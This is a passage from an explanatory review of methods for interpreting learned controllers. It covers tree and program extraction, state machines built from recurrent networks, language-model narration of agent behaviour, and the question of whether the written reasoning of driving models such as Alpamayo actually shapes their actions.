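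One remedy is pruning. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify an extracted tree one edit at a time, run the edited tree on the task, and keep the edit only if a statistical test shows that performance has not dropped by more than a set margin. This protects the tree's performance but not its fidelity, because a pruned tree that acts differently from the network still passes if it performs the task well enough.

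### Programs within a grammar

A tree makes each decision from the current readings, whereas a program can also do arithmetic on past ones. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their method also uses a grammar, but it defines the allowed programs rather than the allowed sequences of actions.

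The full programming language allows too many programs to search, so an engineer first writes a "sketch", a narrower grammar that fixes the program's general form. For the racing car, the sketch required if-then-else conditions that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller, the standard tool of industrial control, computes its correction from the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing. The search then has to find the conditions and the numerical values.

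The method starts from a network that already drives well. It records the network's sensor histories over a lap and looks for a first program that gives similar outputs. It then tries variants with a similar structure, tunes the numbers in each, and keeps the variant whose actions have the smallest total distance from the network's. After each round, the current program drives a lap, and the network supplies the actions it would have taken in the situations that arose, as in VIPER. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

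One resulting program controls acceleration. It receives 29 sensor histories and uses only two, the engine speed r (scaled from 0 to 1) and the car's position across the track:

acceleration = 3.97e + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of e) + 48.79 × (previous r − current r)

Here e is the target engine speed minus r. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The car speeds up when the engine is turning slower than the target and eases off as the engine speeds up. An engineer could check this line by line, but could not tell from the formula why the targets are 0.44 and 0.40, which are just the numbers that worked best.

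The programs were slower than the network but steered much more smoothly. On the easier of two tracks, the programs took 61.6 seconds per lap, compared with 54.3 for the network. On the harder one, they took 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds. On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the programs finished every time, while the network crashed every time.

Verma and colleagues present this as an advantage of programs, and it is one for anyone who wants a good driver. It is also strong evidence that the programs do not describe the network. An operator who used them to predict how the network would drive on a new track would have wrongly expected a slow, clean lap.

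The approach also works with simpler searches. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) found short, readable programs that swung up a pendulum almost as well as the controllers they imitated.

### State machines from a network's memory

Some controllers are recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. A tree that uses only the current readings cannot represent this memory. The state machines of Pan and colleagues, described above, come from clustering observations. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) instead extract a state machine from the network's memory.

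They first run the network and record its memory and its internal summary of each observation. They then train one autoencoder for the memory and another for the summaries, each with a compressed code that may contain only the values −1, 0 and 1. A code with four such values can take at most 3⁴ = 81 forms, so a continuous memory becomes one of a limited number of symbols. They insert both autoencoders into the network, so that everything it remembers and observes passes through these codes. If this changes the network's behaviour, they train it further to bring its action probabilities back towards those of the original.

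The altered network now works as a state machine. Koul and colleagues run it, list each distinct memory code as a state, and tabulate which state follows each combination of state and observation code. Each state has one action. A standard algorithm then merges interchangeable states.

They tested the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct state machines, and it recovered them. One task needs no memory, and in another the observations are useless and the controller has to count steps. Few extraction methods are tested this way, and the test is better evidence than a fidelity score because it checks the machine's structure as well as its output. On Pong, the method reduced a network with a perfect score to a machine with three memory states and ten observation symbols.

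A small machine can still be hard to understand. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that the final merging step combines situations that look quite different to a person, because it preserves only the machine's logic. They therefore start from the unmerged machine, collapse long stretches in which only one thing can happen, and keep the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

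They then delete all but one branch at a decision point and check whether the score falls. For all seven Atari games, they could delete every branch that depended on the observation without losing performance. In one machine for Space Invaders, this removed all 102 decision points, and the score stayed at 1,820. The games were deterministic, so a fixed series of moves worked every time.

This undermines explanations that infer a controller's purpose from what it responds to. Suppose a display highlights an enemy on the screen just before the controller moves, and someone concludes that the controller moved to avoid the enemy. The unpruned network may well have responded to those pixels, since it did branch on what it observed, but the response did not improve its score. The explanation would therefore be wrong about the purpose of the move, even though it correctly identified the trigger.

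On cart-pole, by contrast, pruning left two decision points, and the researchers could make sense of both. On the harder Lunar Lander task, in which a craft has to land gently, one machine still had 184 decision points and 1,387 states after pruning, too many to read.

### Continuous actions and slanted boundaries

Many controllers output a number, such as a torque or a steering angle, so a surrogate will almost never match the controller's output exactly. Researchers therefore measure fidelity by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two outputs. A tree that gives one fixed value per leaf needs many leaves to approximate a smooth output.

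In *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), each leaf of the tree holds a linear formula for the action instead of a fixed value, and each split can use a weighted sum of several readings, which makes the boundary slanted ("oblique"). In the invented car example, the network's daylight boundary is the curve v² = 6d, which a tree with one reading per split can only approximate in steps. Two slanted conditions are enough for the nine bright states: brake if v is over 0.2d + 6.5 or over 0.5d + 2.5.

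ORCAID first runs the network and groups the states it visits into clusters, so that common situations do not outweigh rare ones. It samples new states near the cluster centres and records the network's action in each. To choose a split, it tries many random slanted boundaries, improves the best by an evolutionary search if the error is still too high, and drops readings that contribute little. It then merges neighbouring regions where one formula fits nearly as well as two, and repeats the process with states in which the surrogate's output differed greatly from the network's.

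The table compares ORCAID with Cubist, an older rule learner that uses one reading per condition, on nine simulated tasks. Return is the surrogate's score as a share of the network's, error is the mean squared error in thousandths, and size is the count of numbers and conditions in the rules.

| Task | ORCAID return | ORCAID error | ORCAID size | Cubist return | Cubist error | Cubist size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
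| Mountain Car | 98% | 17 | 24 | 97% | 22 | 49 |
| Pendulum | 92% | 24 | 59 | 95% | 21 | 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 71 | 316 | 88% | 64 | 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% | 15 | 19 | 82% | 8 | 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% | 12 | 146 | 69% | 12 | 1,595 |
| Reacher | 80% | 3 | 457 | 81% | 2 | 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 59 | 62 | 101% | 36 | 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89% | 51 | 720 | 86% | 46 | 850 |
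| Half Cheetah | 78% | 51 | 3,215 | 85% | 42 | 7,500 |

ORCAID's clear advantage is size. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also claim better fidelity than existing methods. That holds against ordinary decision trees on most tasks, but Cubist has a lower average error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks.

Low error did not guarantee a good return either. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an ordinary decision tree had an error of 56, compared with ORCAID's 51, but earned only 17% of the network's return. Small errors add up when each action affects the next reading, and a hopping robot that leans slightly too far soon falls over.

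It is less clear that people can read the rules. For the pendulum, one of ORCAID's conditions is that 0.24y + 0.97w is at least 0.60, where y is a coordinate of the tip and w is the angular velocity. An engineer can tell that this mostly means "turning fast in one direction", but an operator might not. The rules for Half Cheetah need over 3,000 such numbers. In place of a human study, six language models graded the surrogates on 15 questions and mostly graded ORCAID higher. Some questions were about whether there were too many regions or parameters, so the grades partly repeat the size comparison.

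The rules did lead to a useful test of the networks. A simulated swimmer has a symmetric body, so a rule that works when it bends one way should work when it bends the other. The researchers mirrored a rule's condition and made the rule override the network wherever the mirrored condition held. On this task, 61% of these trials produced an improvement, of up to 4.2%, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry. This is stronger evidence about the network than a fidelity score, because it comes from changing the network's actions and measuring the effect.

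### Failures on one side only

A surrogate can fail in cases that the network handles correctly. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball in play. Both the tree and the network scored perfectly in testing. An automatic prover found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the tree's paddle moves back and forth and misses it. The original network handled that case correctly. The team added one node to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses.

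The proof does not apply to the network. Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way to know whether the network fails in other cases. Sometimes the tree and the network share a weakness. On a version of cart-pole, both had perfect scores, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position.

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked systematically for such failures in short formulas that stand in for a network that swings up a pendulum and balances it. A simulator computes the pendulum's motion in small time steps, using one of several standard schemes. A sound controller should not depend on the scheme, since a real pendulum uses none of them. The table gives average returns, where zero is perfect.

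| Controller | Scheme used in training | Different scheme, same time step |
|---|---|---|
| Formula published by other researchers | −150 | −703 |
| Formula by Cyranka and colleagues | −165 | −659 |
| Small network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Original deep network | −149 | −138 |

In the first column, the published formula looks as good as the deep network. Under the other scheme, the formula leaves the pendulum swinging endlessly from some starting positions instead of settling upright. Cyranka and colleagues proved that these endless swings exist and are not numerical accidents, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error.

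Failures can also appear without changing the simulator. An automated search for bad starting positions found a 1,000-step run in the original training simulator in which one of the team's formulas scored −9,869.6, the score for hanging straight down throughout (−π² per step). The worst run it found for the deep network under the same conditions scored −426.4.

The deep network also had such failures. In a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, its average return was 761 under one scheme with a halved time step. In that setting, the search found a 2,000-step run that scored −396,075, with the usual rule for ending a failed run switched off. An average return can hide a disastrous run, just as average fidelity hides state I.

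Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Results on their two tasks support this, but the racing programs are evidence against it, since they finished on tracks where a large network crashed. One possible reason for the difference is that the racing programs had to be built from PID controllers, which engineers have long used because they behave predictably, while the pendulum formulas came from a much freer search over algebraic expressions.

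### Explaining the network or replacing it

An engineer with a good surrogate can use it to explain the network or replace the network with it. If the surrogate replaces the network, faithfulness is no longer in question, because the explanation is the controller itself, as in fuzzy control. Proofs about the surrogate, such as the one for simplified Pong, then apply to the running controller.

Extracted controllers usually perform worse than the original network, but the gap varies widely. The racing programs took 13% longer per lap on one track and 45% longer on the other. ORCAID's rules earned between 78% and 103% of the network's return. VIPER's trees matched their networks on Pong and cart-pole, and on Half Cheetah a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 96% of the network's return. The pendulum formulas performed almost as well as the network on average but much worse in the cases that the average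 left out, so engineers should search for bad cases before replacing a network.

Replacement also explains only the readable part of the system, as with the robot navigator built from Advisors. VIPER's Pong tree uses the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software extracts from the image. Verma and colleagues used only numerical sensor readings. A car that drives from camera images would still need a network to estimate d and v.

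If the network stays in control, the surrogate has to match its mistakes as well as its successes. Many extraction methods aim for good control instead. VIPER gives little weight to states where the choice of action hardly matters, the racing search picks its final program by reward, and Cyranka and colleagues had to retune their pendulum formula for reward after fitting it, because the fitted version averaged a reward of only −1,061. These steps improve the surrogate as a controller but can make it describe the network less accurately. For the invented car, a surrogate tuned for good driving would probably lose the rule about dark images, since the car drives better without it. That would be an improvement if the surrogate replaced the network, but an operator who relied on it as an explanation would not expect the network to brake in state I.

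## Turning recorded behaviour into sentences

A rule such as "0.24y + 0.97w is at least 0.60" may satisfy an engineer, but an operator who asks why a machine has stopped wants a sentence. Several methods produce one without altering the controller, and they differ mainly in how they choose the words. An engineer can fix the vocabulary in advance, a language model can write freely from a few facts about the controller, or a network can learn to write from people's remarks. In that order, the sentences become more natural but less closely connected to the controller.

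### A fixed list of phrases

Hayes and Shah's program answers three kinds of question about a controller: when it takes a certain action, what it does in certain conditions, and why it did not do something. An engineer first writes a list of predicates (yes-or-no tests on the state) and pairs each with a phrase. While the controller runs, the program records its states and actions, and it builds its answers from the phrases.

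Suppose the engineer gives the invented car three predicates: "the gap is too short for the speed" (v²/(2d) is over 3), "the image is dark" (b is under 0.2) and "I am closing fast" (v is at least 15). An operator asks when the car brakes. The program takes the ten recorded states and sorts them by their results on the three tests:

| Gap too short | Dark | Closing fast | States | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
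| yes | no | no | C, H | brake |
| yes | no | yes | D, F, J | brake |
| no | yes | no | I | brake |
| no | no | no | A, B, G | no braking |
| no | no | yes | E | no braking |

It then looks for the shortest logical expression that is true in every braking row and false in the others. Written out in full, the braking rows are:

(short and not dark and not fast) or (short and not dark and fast) or (not short and dark and not fast)

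The rows for C and D differ only in "fast", so they merge into "short and not dark". Hayes and Shah use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logic circuits, to repeat such merges until no more are possible. Three of the eight possible combinations never occurred in the record, including a fast approach in the dark. If the algorithm can count each of these as braking or not braking, whichever makes the result shorter, the expression shrinks to "short or dark". A template turns this into the sentence "I brake when the gap is too short for the speed or the image is dark".

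That answer is correct, although the last step was a guess about what the car would do in three situations it had never encountered. If the record covered only daylight, the same steps would produce "I brake when the gap is too short for the speed". That sentence would sound just as certain, and an operator could not tell from it that the record contained no dark images.

The effect of a missing predicate is easier to see. Without "the image is dark", states A and I have the same results on every remaining test but opposite actions, so no expression can separate them. A program can report this clash, which tells the engineer that the network responds to something the vocabulary cannot express. The same happens if the engineer replaces "too short for the speed" with "the gap is under 25 m", because states B and C then clash. This is an advantage of a fixed vocabulary, since a language model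 would write an explanation anyway.

To answer a "why not" question, the program can compare the current state with the expression. In state B, the car did not brake because the gap was long enough for the speed and the image was not dark. Hayes and Shah demonstrated their method on hand-written control logic and on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including deep networks. It works on all of them because it does not examine their internal workings.

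### Verified answers

Bayani and Mitsch (2020) object that an explanation built from samples of a network's behaviour can't be guaranteed to match the network. Their program, Fanoos, needs access to the network itself and reasons about whole regions of states. Each region is a box, defined by a range for every input.

For the invented car, one box might cover bright images with gaps from 10 to 40 m and closing speeds from 5 to 10 m/s. The required deceleration is lowest for the slowest speed and longest gap (0.31 m/s²) and highest for the fastest speed and shortest gap (5 m/s²). Some of these values are over 3 m/s², so the car may brake somewhere in the box, and the program splits it. Between 25 and 40 m the required deceleration can't exceed 2 m/s², which proves that the car never brakes there, so the program discards that half. Between 10 and 25 m the car may brake, so the program either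 splits that half again or keeps it. A real network has no such formula, so the program passes the input ranges through the network layer by layer to find a range for the output.

If the splitting stops here, the kept box contains state C, in which the car brakes, and states B and G, in which it doesn't. The answer is therefore guaranteed to include every situation that fits the question, but it may also include some that don't. An operator could conclude that the car will not brake outside the described states, as long as the inputs stay within the ranges that the engineer set for the analysis, but not that it will brake inside them. In ordinary English, someone who asks "when do you brake?" seems to be asking for states in which the car will brake.

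Fanoos gives verified answers to three types of question: "when do you", for the inputs that can lead to some output; "what do you do when", for the outputs that some inputs can lead to; and "what are the circumstances in which", for combinations of the two. If the user adds "usually" to any of these, Fanoos answers from random samples instead, without proof. Sampling can be useful because a proof also has to cover cases too rare to come up in practice.

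The program describes the boxes in words by finding predicates that hold throughout a box but fail just outside it, then picking a small set that covers all the boxes. Where no predicate fits, it prints the numerical ranges. Bayani and Mitsch tried this on a published network that balances a two-part pole on a moving cart. The network reads seven values and outputs a force for the cart and an estimate of how well the balancing is going. The vocabulary had 78 predicates, such as "pole 2 angle high".

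Users can ask for a more or less abstract answer. One line in a sample answer contained a single condition, that the cart's position was "near normal levels". When the user asked for less abstraction, one new line combined five conditions: the first part of the pole had a near-normal angle and rate of change, the second part had a high angle and a low rate of change, and the cart's velocity was low. In one case, a request for more abstraction cut an answer from 32 descriptions to 3.

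The program changes the abstraction mostly by changing the size of the boxes. Larger boxes still include every state that fits the question, but they also include more states that don't. Neither of the two scores beside each line measures this excess. For "near normal levels" the scores were 0.46 and 0.61, meaning that 46% of the volume of the boxes found was covered by that phrase alone, and 61% was covered by it in total. Bayani and Mitsch did not compute how much of the remaining space each phrase also covers, because this would take much more computation. If I were an operator, I would want that figure most, since a cart's position is near normal most of the time.

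The evidence that the requests work comes from more than 130 simulated conversations with random questions about the pendulum and a model of computer usage. For the pendulum, a request for more abstraction typically removed two or three alternatives and four or five named predicates from the answer. No people took part, so the tests cannot show whether anyone understood the answers. The proofs also extend only as far as the network's output. Bayani and Mitsch point out that a car's controller may attempt a hard stop but get a different result because of ice on the road.

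### Giving a language model the tree's path

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) replaced the template with GPT-4 in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*. They fit a decision tree to the controller's recorded behaviour, much as VIPER does. To explain an action, they follow the tree from its first test to the leaf and list every test on the way. They give GPT-4 this list as plain statements, along with the action, a description of the environment and some sample explanations.

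The test environment is a grid of 20 rooms in which a medic rescues victims and an engineer clears rubble. One sample list, for an engineer who moves one room east, has 32 statements, more than half of them about rooms that neither the engineer nor the medic is in. A human expert wrote the sample explanation to show GPT-4 what to do. The expert picked out the statement that there is rubble two rooms to the east, and concluded that the engineer seems to be looking for rubble and may be heading there. But the expert supplied both the purpose and the destination, since the list contains no purposes and also mentions rubble in another room, further away.

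A further problem is that the instructions to GPT-4 describe the list as the features that the agent chose to look at. The tree tested those features, and the agent may have used others. For example, the ten-state tree for the invented car brakes in state C because the brightness is under 0.75, which is the only test on the path. A language model would reasonably write that the car braked because of poor visibility, although the network braked because the gap was too short.

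*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, a later paper from the same project, reports that, as a safeguard, the system explains an action only if the tree would have chosen it too. The trees agreed with the original agents on 83% to 100% of actions in the rescue task, 78% in the game Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks. The safeguard does not help in state C, where the tree chooses the right action for the wrong reason. It also leaves an operator with no explanation for the actions that the tree failed to predict, which may well be the surprising ones.

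### How often the explanations were right

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared giving GPT-4 the path with giving it recorded examples of the agent's states and actions, or only the current observation. Each agent followed one of three strategies: rescue victims and clear rubble as soon as it finds them, search every room first, or walk a fixed route and ignore everything.

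The agents in the 2025 paper ran on hand-written rules, not neural networks. This strengthens the test because the researchers knew the correct explanation and did not have to judge by what sounded right. It also makes the test easier, since a trained network's behaviour may not fit any short description.

The table gives the share of explanations that identified the strategy. "Ambiguous" means the rescue-first and search-first strategies both lead to the current action and differ only at the next step.

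| Strategy and situation | Path | Examples | Observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first, distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue first, goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue first, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search first, distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search first, goal one step away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search first, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

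Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent would rescue people as soon as possible. This was wrong in every ambiguous search-first case, because GPT-4 was explaining what a sensible rescue robot would do rather than what this agent was doing. Its general knowledge also caused smaller errors. For example, it assumed that rubble blocks movement, so the researchers had to tell it that in this game rubble does not.

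The path helped much less with details. For search-first agents with a distant goal, 90% of the path-based explanations gave the right strategy, but only 25% gave the right destination. For search-first agents one step from their goal, 70% of the path-based explanations gave the right destination, compared with 95% with examples and 90% with the observation alone. This is a second exception to the path's advantage, although Zhang and colleagues write that distant rescue-first goals were the only one.

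The path did reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. They appeared in 0% to 15% of path-based explanations, depending on the strategy and situation, and in 12% to 60% of those based on the observation alone. GPT-4 sometimes hallucinated more when given recorded examples than when given no information about the agent's behaviour, because without that information it made more cautious claims and had fewer chances to be wrong.

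GPT-4 then predicted the agent's next action from its own explanation. With the path, it was right at least 80% of the time in five of the seven situations. Its accuracy was only 40% for rescue-first agents one step from their goal, probably because the path covers the current action and contains little about what comes after it. On the fixed route, its accuracy was also 40% with the path but 65% with recorded examples. Its explanations from those examples identified the agent's movement north and south but never gave the right reason for it. A correct prediction therefore does not show that the explanation is correct, even when the same model produces both.

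### How well readers predicted the agent

In the later of the two 2023 studies, 40 people made 1,106 pairwise comparisons of explanations, choosing the more helpful one each time. They preferred the path-based text to a template version of the same path and to the text based on examples. They did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based text. About half of the example-based explanations contained factual or reasoning errors, but this did not significantly affect people's choices.

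*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations* used a more demanding test. Its 29 participants, mostly students, watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Path-based explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, the template or the example-based text. The odds of a correct answer were about 4, 14 and 18 times higher in these comparisons, but the main text and the appendix assign the figures to different comparisons, so it is unclear which gap was the largest. The human expert's explanations did not lead to significantly better predictions than the path-based ones, but only 16 pairs of answers differed between the two, too few to show that they are equally good.

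The same participants' preferences did not match how much each text helped them make predictions. The path-based text helped them much more than the example-based text, but they showed no significant preference for it. They preferred the human expert's text to the path-based text, although the expert's text did not lead to significantly better predictions.

In interviews, some participants said they knew that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but had still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. They also could not identify false statements, and the statements they marked as false had no significant relation to those that were. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about asking people to judge faithfulness. Evaluations of such systems should measure what readers can predict and give little weight to what they prefer.

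A language model can also answer follow-up questions. In a small study of 10 people, Zhang and colleagues found that participants valued this mainly when the agent surprised them by searching first. When the agent rescued people promptly, the first explanation was enough. Some questions were hypothetical, such as what the agent would do if a room contained rubble. GPT-4 answers these by reasoning from the agent's path and its own earlier text. An engineer who has the controller can get a better answer by running it on a changed input.

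The method needs named inputs, because splitting a decision tree on single pixels isn't useful. It would suit a controller in a chemical plant or power grid, which reads temperatures, flows or voltages, better than a car that drives from camera images. The researchers accept that nothing guarantees the text reflects the agent's actual decision process, but they argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough ideas people form about what a pet wants. That standard seems fair for anticipating routine behaviour, but it is a poor basis for investigating an accident, where the exact cause matters.

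### Learning from people's remarks

Upol Ehsan and colleagues produced more fluent language with a method they call rationalization, which explains a machine's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), they asked people to explain their moves while playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a busy road and a river. A network learned from these explanations to turn a game state and a move into a similar remark. The researchers then used it to comment on the moves of a separate game-playing agent, and people rated the comments on qualities such as how understandable and human-like they were.

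The training remarks came from human players explaining their own moves, such as jumping left to avoid a truck. The network learned from them which reasons people give in which situations. If the agent jumps left in the same situation for some other reason, the generated comment will still be about the truck. Ehsan and colleagues say openly that they wanted quick, natural explanations that people could relate to, and they do not claim to expose the agent's computation.

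*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Jinkyu Kim and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar idea to driving. People watched dashboard videos and wrote what the car was doing and why, for example that it was slowing because the light ahead had turned red. One network learned to predict the car's acceleration and changes of course from the video, and a second learned to write the sentences. Here too, the training sentences explained a human driver's behaviour as other people understood it.

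Training on human-written explanations rewards plausibility because a text network usually learns by minimising −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the sentence that a person wrote. Suppose the invented car brakes in state I and the person writes "it slowed for the car ahead". A narrator that gives this sentence a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. Another narrator has learned that the controller brakes in the dark, so it favours "it slowed because the image was dark" and gives the person's sentence a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of 3.00. Training would make the second narrator less likely to produce the true explanation and more likely to produce the human one. More data of the same kind would not help, because the annotators cannot see what the controller responds to.

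Kim and colleagues tried to use attention to link the explanations to the controller. Their driving network gives each region of the image a weight, and the weights add up to one. In one version, the text network had to use the driving network's weights. In another, it computed its own weights, and training penalised differences from the driving network's. Both versions discourage the text network from describing a pedestrian on the left when the controller's weights are concentrated on the right.

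This gives the text a real link to the controller, which the Frogger comments lack, but the link covers only which parts of the image the two networks attend to. Both can give the same weight to the car ahead while the text describes its distance and the controller responds to its brake lights. The studies that Jacovi and Goldberg mention also suggest that attention may be a poor guide to what caused an action. Darkness is a particularly awkward case because it affects the whole image. The attention weights must add up to one whatever the cause, so they will still highlight some part of the image, and in state I that might well be the car ahead.

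### Explanations from the agent's own rewards

*Experiential Explanations*, a 2022 paper by Amal Alabdulkarim and colleagues, draws the content of its explanations from the agent's training. A reinforcement learning agent typically estimates the total future reward of each option, and the separate rewards and penalties can't be recovered from that total. Suppose a delivery robot can pass a staircase or take a longer route. If it passes the stairs, it expects 10 points for the delivery and loses 6 for the risk of falling, which makes 4. The longer route gives 8 points for a later delivery and has no risk of falling. The robot compares 4 with 8 and takes the longer route, but the two totals don't show that it did so because of the stairs.

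The researchers therefore train additional models, called influence predictors, alongside the agent. Each learns how strongly a particular source of reward or penalty affects the agent in different states. When someone asks why the robot didn't take the short route, the system compares the predictors' values along both routes and can generate the explanation that the stairs made the short route worse. In the researchers' studies, people given such explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than people given other standard types.

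The predictors are still separate from the policy, which never uses them, so an explanation based on them may favour a different action from the one the agent took. They can also explain only what the designers rewarded or penalised. Nobody rewarded the invented car for braking in the dark, so no predictor would correspond to the darkness, and something else would have to supply the explanation for state I.

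## Controllers that write their reasons before they act

Switching off any of the narrators described so far would not change how the controller acts. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), by contrast, one system writes the text and then produces the action. The text can therefore influence the action, but the usual design doesn't guarantee that it will.

### From camera images to a planned path

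Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, makes a good main example because its developers have described it in detail. Cao, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, give these steps:

1. A vision encoder cuts each camera image into small squares and converts them into tokens, the units that a language model reads. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. A language model, called the backbone, reads the image tokens along with the car's recent motion and any instruction, such as a turn to take.
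3. The backbone writes the reasoning trace one token at a time. Each new token depends on the images and on the text so far.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, plans the next 6.4 seconds as 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. The first number in a pair is an acceleration and the second is the curvature of the path.

Simple equations of motion turn these pairs into positions. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and the first pair is an acceleration of −2 m/s² and a curvature of 0.02 per metre, which is a bend with a radius of 50 m. A tenth of a second later the speed is 9.8 m/s, and the car has moved 0.99 m and turned by about 1.1 degrees. The next pair is then applied from this new state. The team first had the model predict positions directly, but sensor noise in the recorded positions made training harder.

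The action expert finds the 64 pairs by flow matching, a relative of the methods behind image generators. It starts from random numbers and improves them in small steps:

new plan = old plan + step size × v(old plan, observation, trace)

Here v, the network's output, is the direction in which to change the plan. With a step size of 0.1 this takes ten steps. The team also used five larger steps, which saved time and made the paths hardly any worse.

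### Why the text can be bypassed

Both the observation and the trace are inputs to v. Most VLAs that write before they act share this feature, and the usual way to write it is

P(action, trace | observation) = P(trace | observation) × P(action | trace, observation)

The first factor covers writing the trace, and the second covers planning. The equation is only the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two outputs, so it does not show that the trace influences the action. The second factor also includes the observation, and the planner may use the observation alone.

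Two versions of the invented car could both always write "the car ahead is too close" in the dark state I, and both always brake. The first version brakes because of the sentence and would drive on if the sentence were "the road is clear". The second brakes because the image is dark, whatever the sentence. So P(brake | "the road is clear", state I) is 0 for the first version and 1 for the second. But neither version ever writes "the road is clear" in state I, so no record of normal driving, however long, could distinguish them. To do that, someone has to change the sentence and see whether the car still brakes.

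Foutter and colleagues define a stricter model in which the second factor is P(action | trace), without the observation. The trace has three parts (a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre), and each part may depend only on the part before it. The path may depend only on the named manoeuvre. A car built this way could not bypass its text, but it would probably drive badly, because "nudge right" does not specify how far or how sharply, and a planner without access to the observation cannot determine either. Tang and colleagues similarly note that a trash bin and a stalled car have little in common as words, though a driver has to steer around both.

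Engineers therefore have a good reason to give the planner the observation directly. But they then have to measure, for each model, how much the path depends on the words.

### How the text reaches the planner

VLAs differ in what they pass from the text to the planner. Manalu and colleagues reviewed these connections when choosing models to test:

| Model | How it produces the path | Where the words can enter |
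|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | The language model continues after the text with tokens that stand for short movements | The words are part of what it reads when choosing each movement |
| Alpamayo | A separate action expert reads the backbone's stored numbers | The stored numbers cover the words, the images and the car's motion |
| ORION | A separate planner reads one summary, the "planning token" | Only through their effect on the summary |
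| OmniDrive | A separate planning module works without the generated text | Nowhere |

Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their tests because its text can't have caused its path. They also left out two models whose output they could not edit cleanly. Impromptu VLA fills in a fixed planning template instead of writing reasons for the particular scene, and AutoDrive-R² writes the path as coordinates within its text.

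AutoVLA connects words to movements most directly of the four, since the same network reads the words and picks the movements. But the network can still use the images and give the words little weight.

Alpamayo's connection is harder to interpret. As the backbone processes each token, it stores a set of numbers for use in processing later tokens. The action expert reads these numbers rather than the words themselves. The numbers stored for a word also reflect the images, because the backbone uses the images to compute them. The entry for "truck" may contain information about how far away the truck is, though the sentence never mentions a distance. Even a planner that read only the entries for the text would therefore receive some information that isn't in the text. ORION's planning token raises the same problem, because a numerical summary can contain more information than the sentence it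 follows.

Later versions of Alpamayo keep this arrangement. NVIDIA says that in Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, the action expert converts the backbone's internal representation into a path.

### Where Alpamayo's reasons come from

A VLA learns what a reason looks like from its training examples. Cao and colleagues found three faults in the examples other teams had used. Some were vague ("be cautious"), and some cited facts irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. Others mentioned events that came after the decision, because the annotator had watched the whole video.

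They call their replacement a "chain of causation", which names a driving decision and only the facts that led to it. Manalu and colleagues describe the released models' traces as single sentences, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane", though several examples in the Alpamayo-R1 paper are two or three sentences long.

To make a label, the team first picks a moment of decision in a 20-second clip, usually half a second before the car starts to brake, steer or speed up. A human annotator then works in two stages:

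- The annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and lists the facts that might matter, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, the colour of a traffic light or the type of lane line.
- The annotator then watches the following six seconds, picks what the car did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, and writes a reason that uses only facts from the first list, plus the route or traffic rules where they apply.

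A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors also check 10% to 20% of them. Under one of the rules, labels should cite the most immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, for example, the label should cite the car ahead, not the light.

People checked only about a tenth of the 700,000 video segments. Large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by similar steps, with the car's recorded path as an extra input. To assess the labels, the team had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The labels scored more than twice as high on causal relationships as free-form text did. Relying on GPT-5's grades alone would be a serious weakness, since GPT-5 had helped produce the labels, but the team also compared its grades with human ones and found that they agreed 92% of the time.

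The two-stage procedure improves on the driving explanations described earlier by keeping future events out of the stated reason. But like those explanations, the labels are an observer's reasons for a recorded drive, not what Alpamayo responds to.

### Training and reported gains

The backbone, Cosmos-Reason, had already learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. Training then has three stages:

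1. The backbone learns to predict the recorded path, written as 128 tokens (64 accelerations and 64 curvatures). The action expert learns to produce the same path by flow matching and takes over this job when the car drives.
2. The model learns to write the chain-of-causation labels and then the path.
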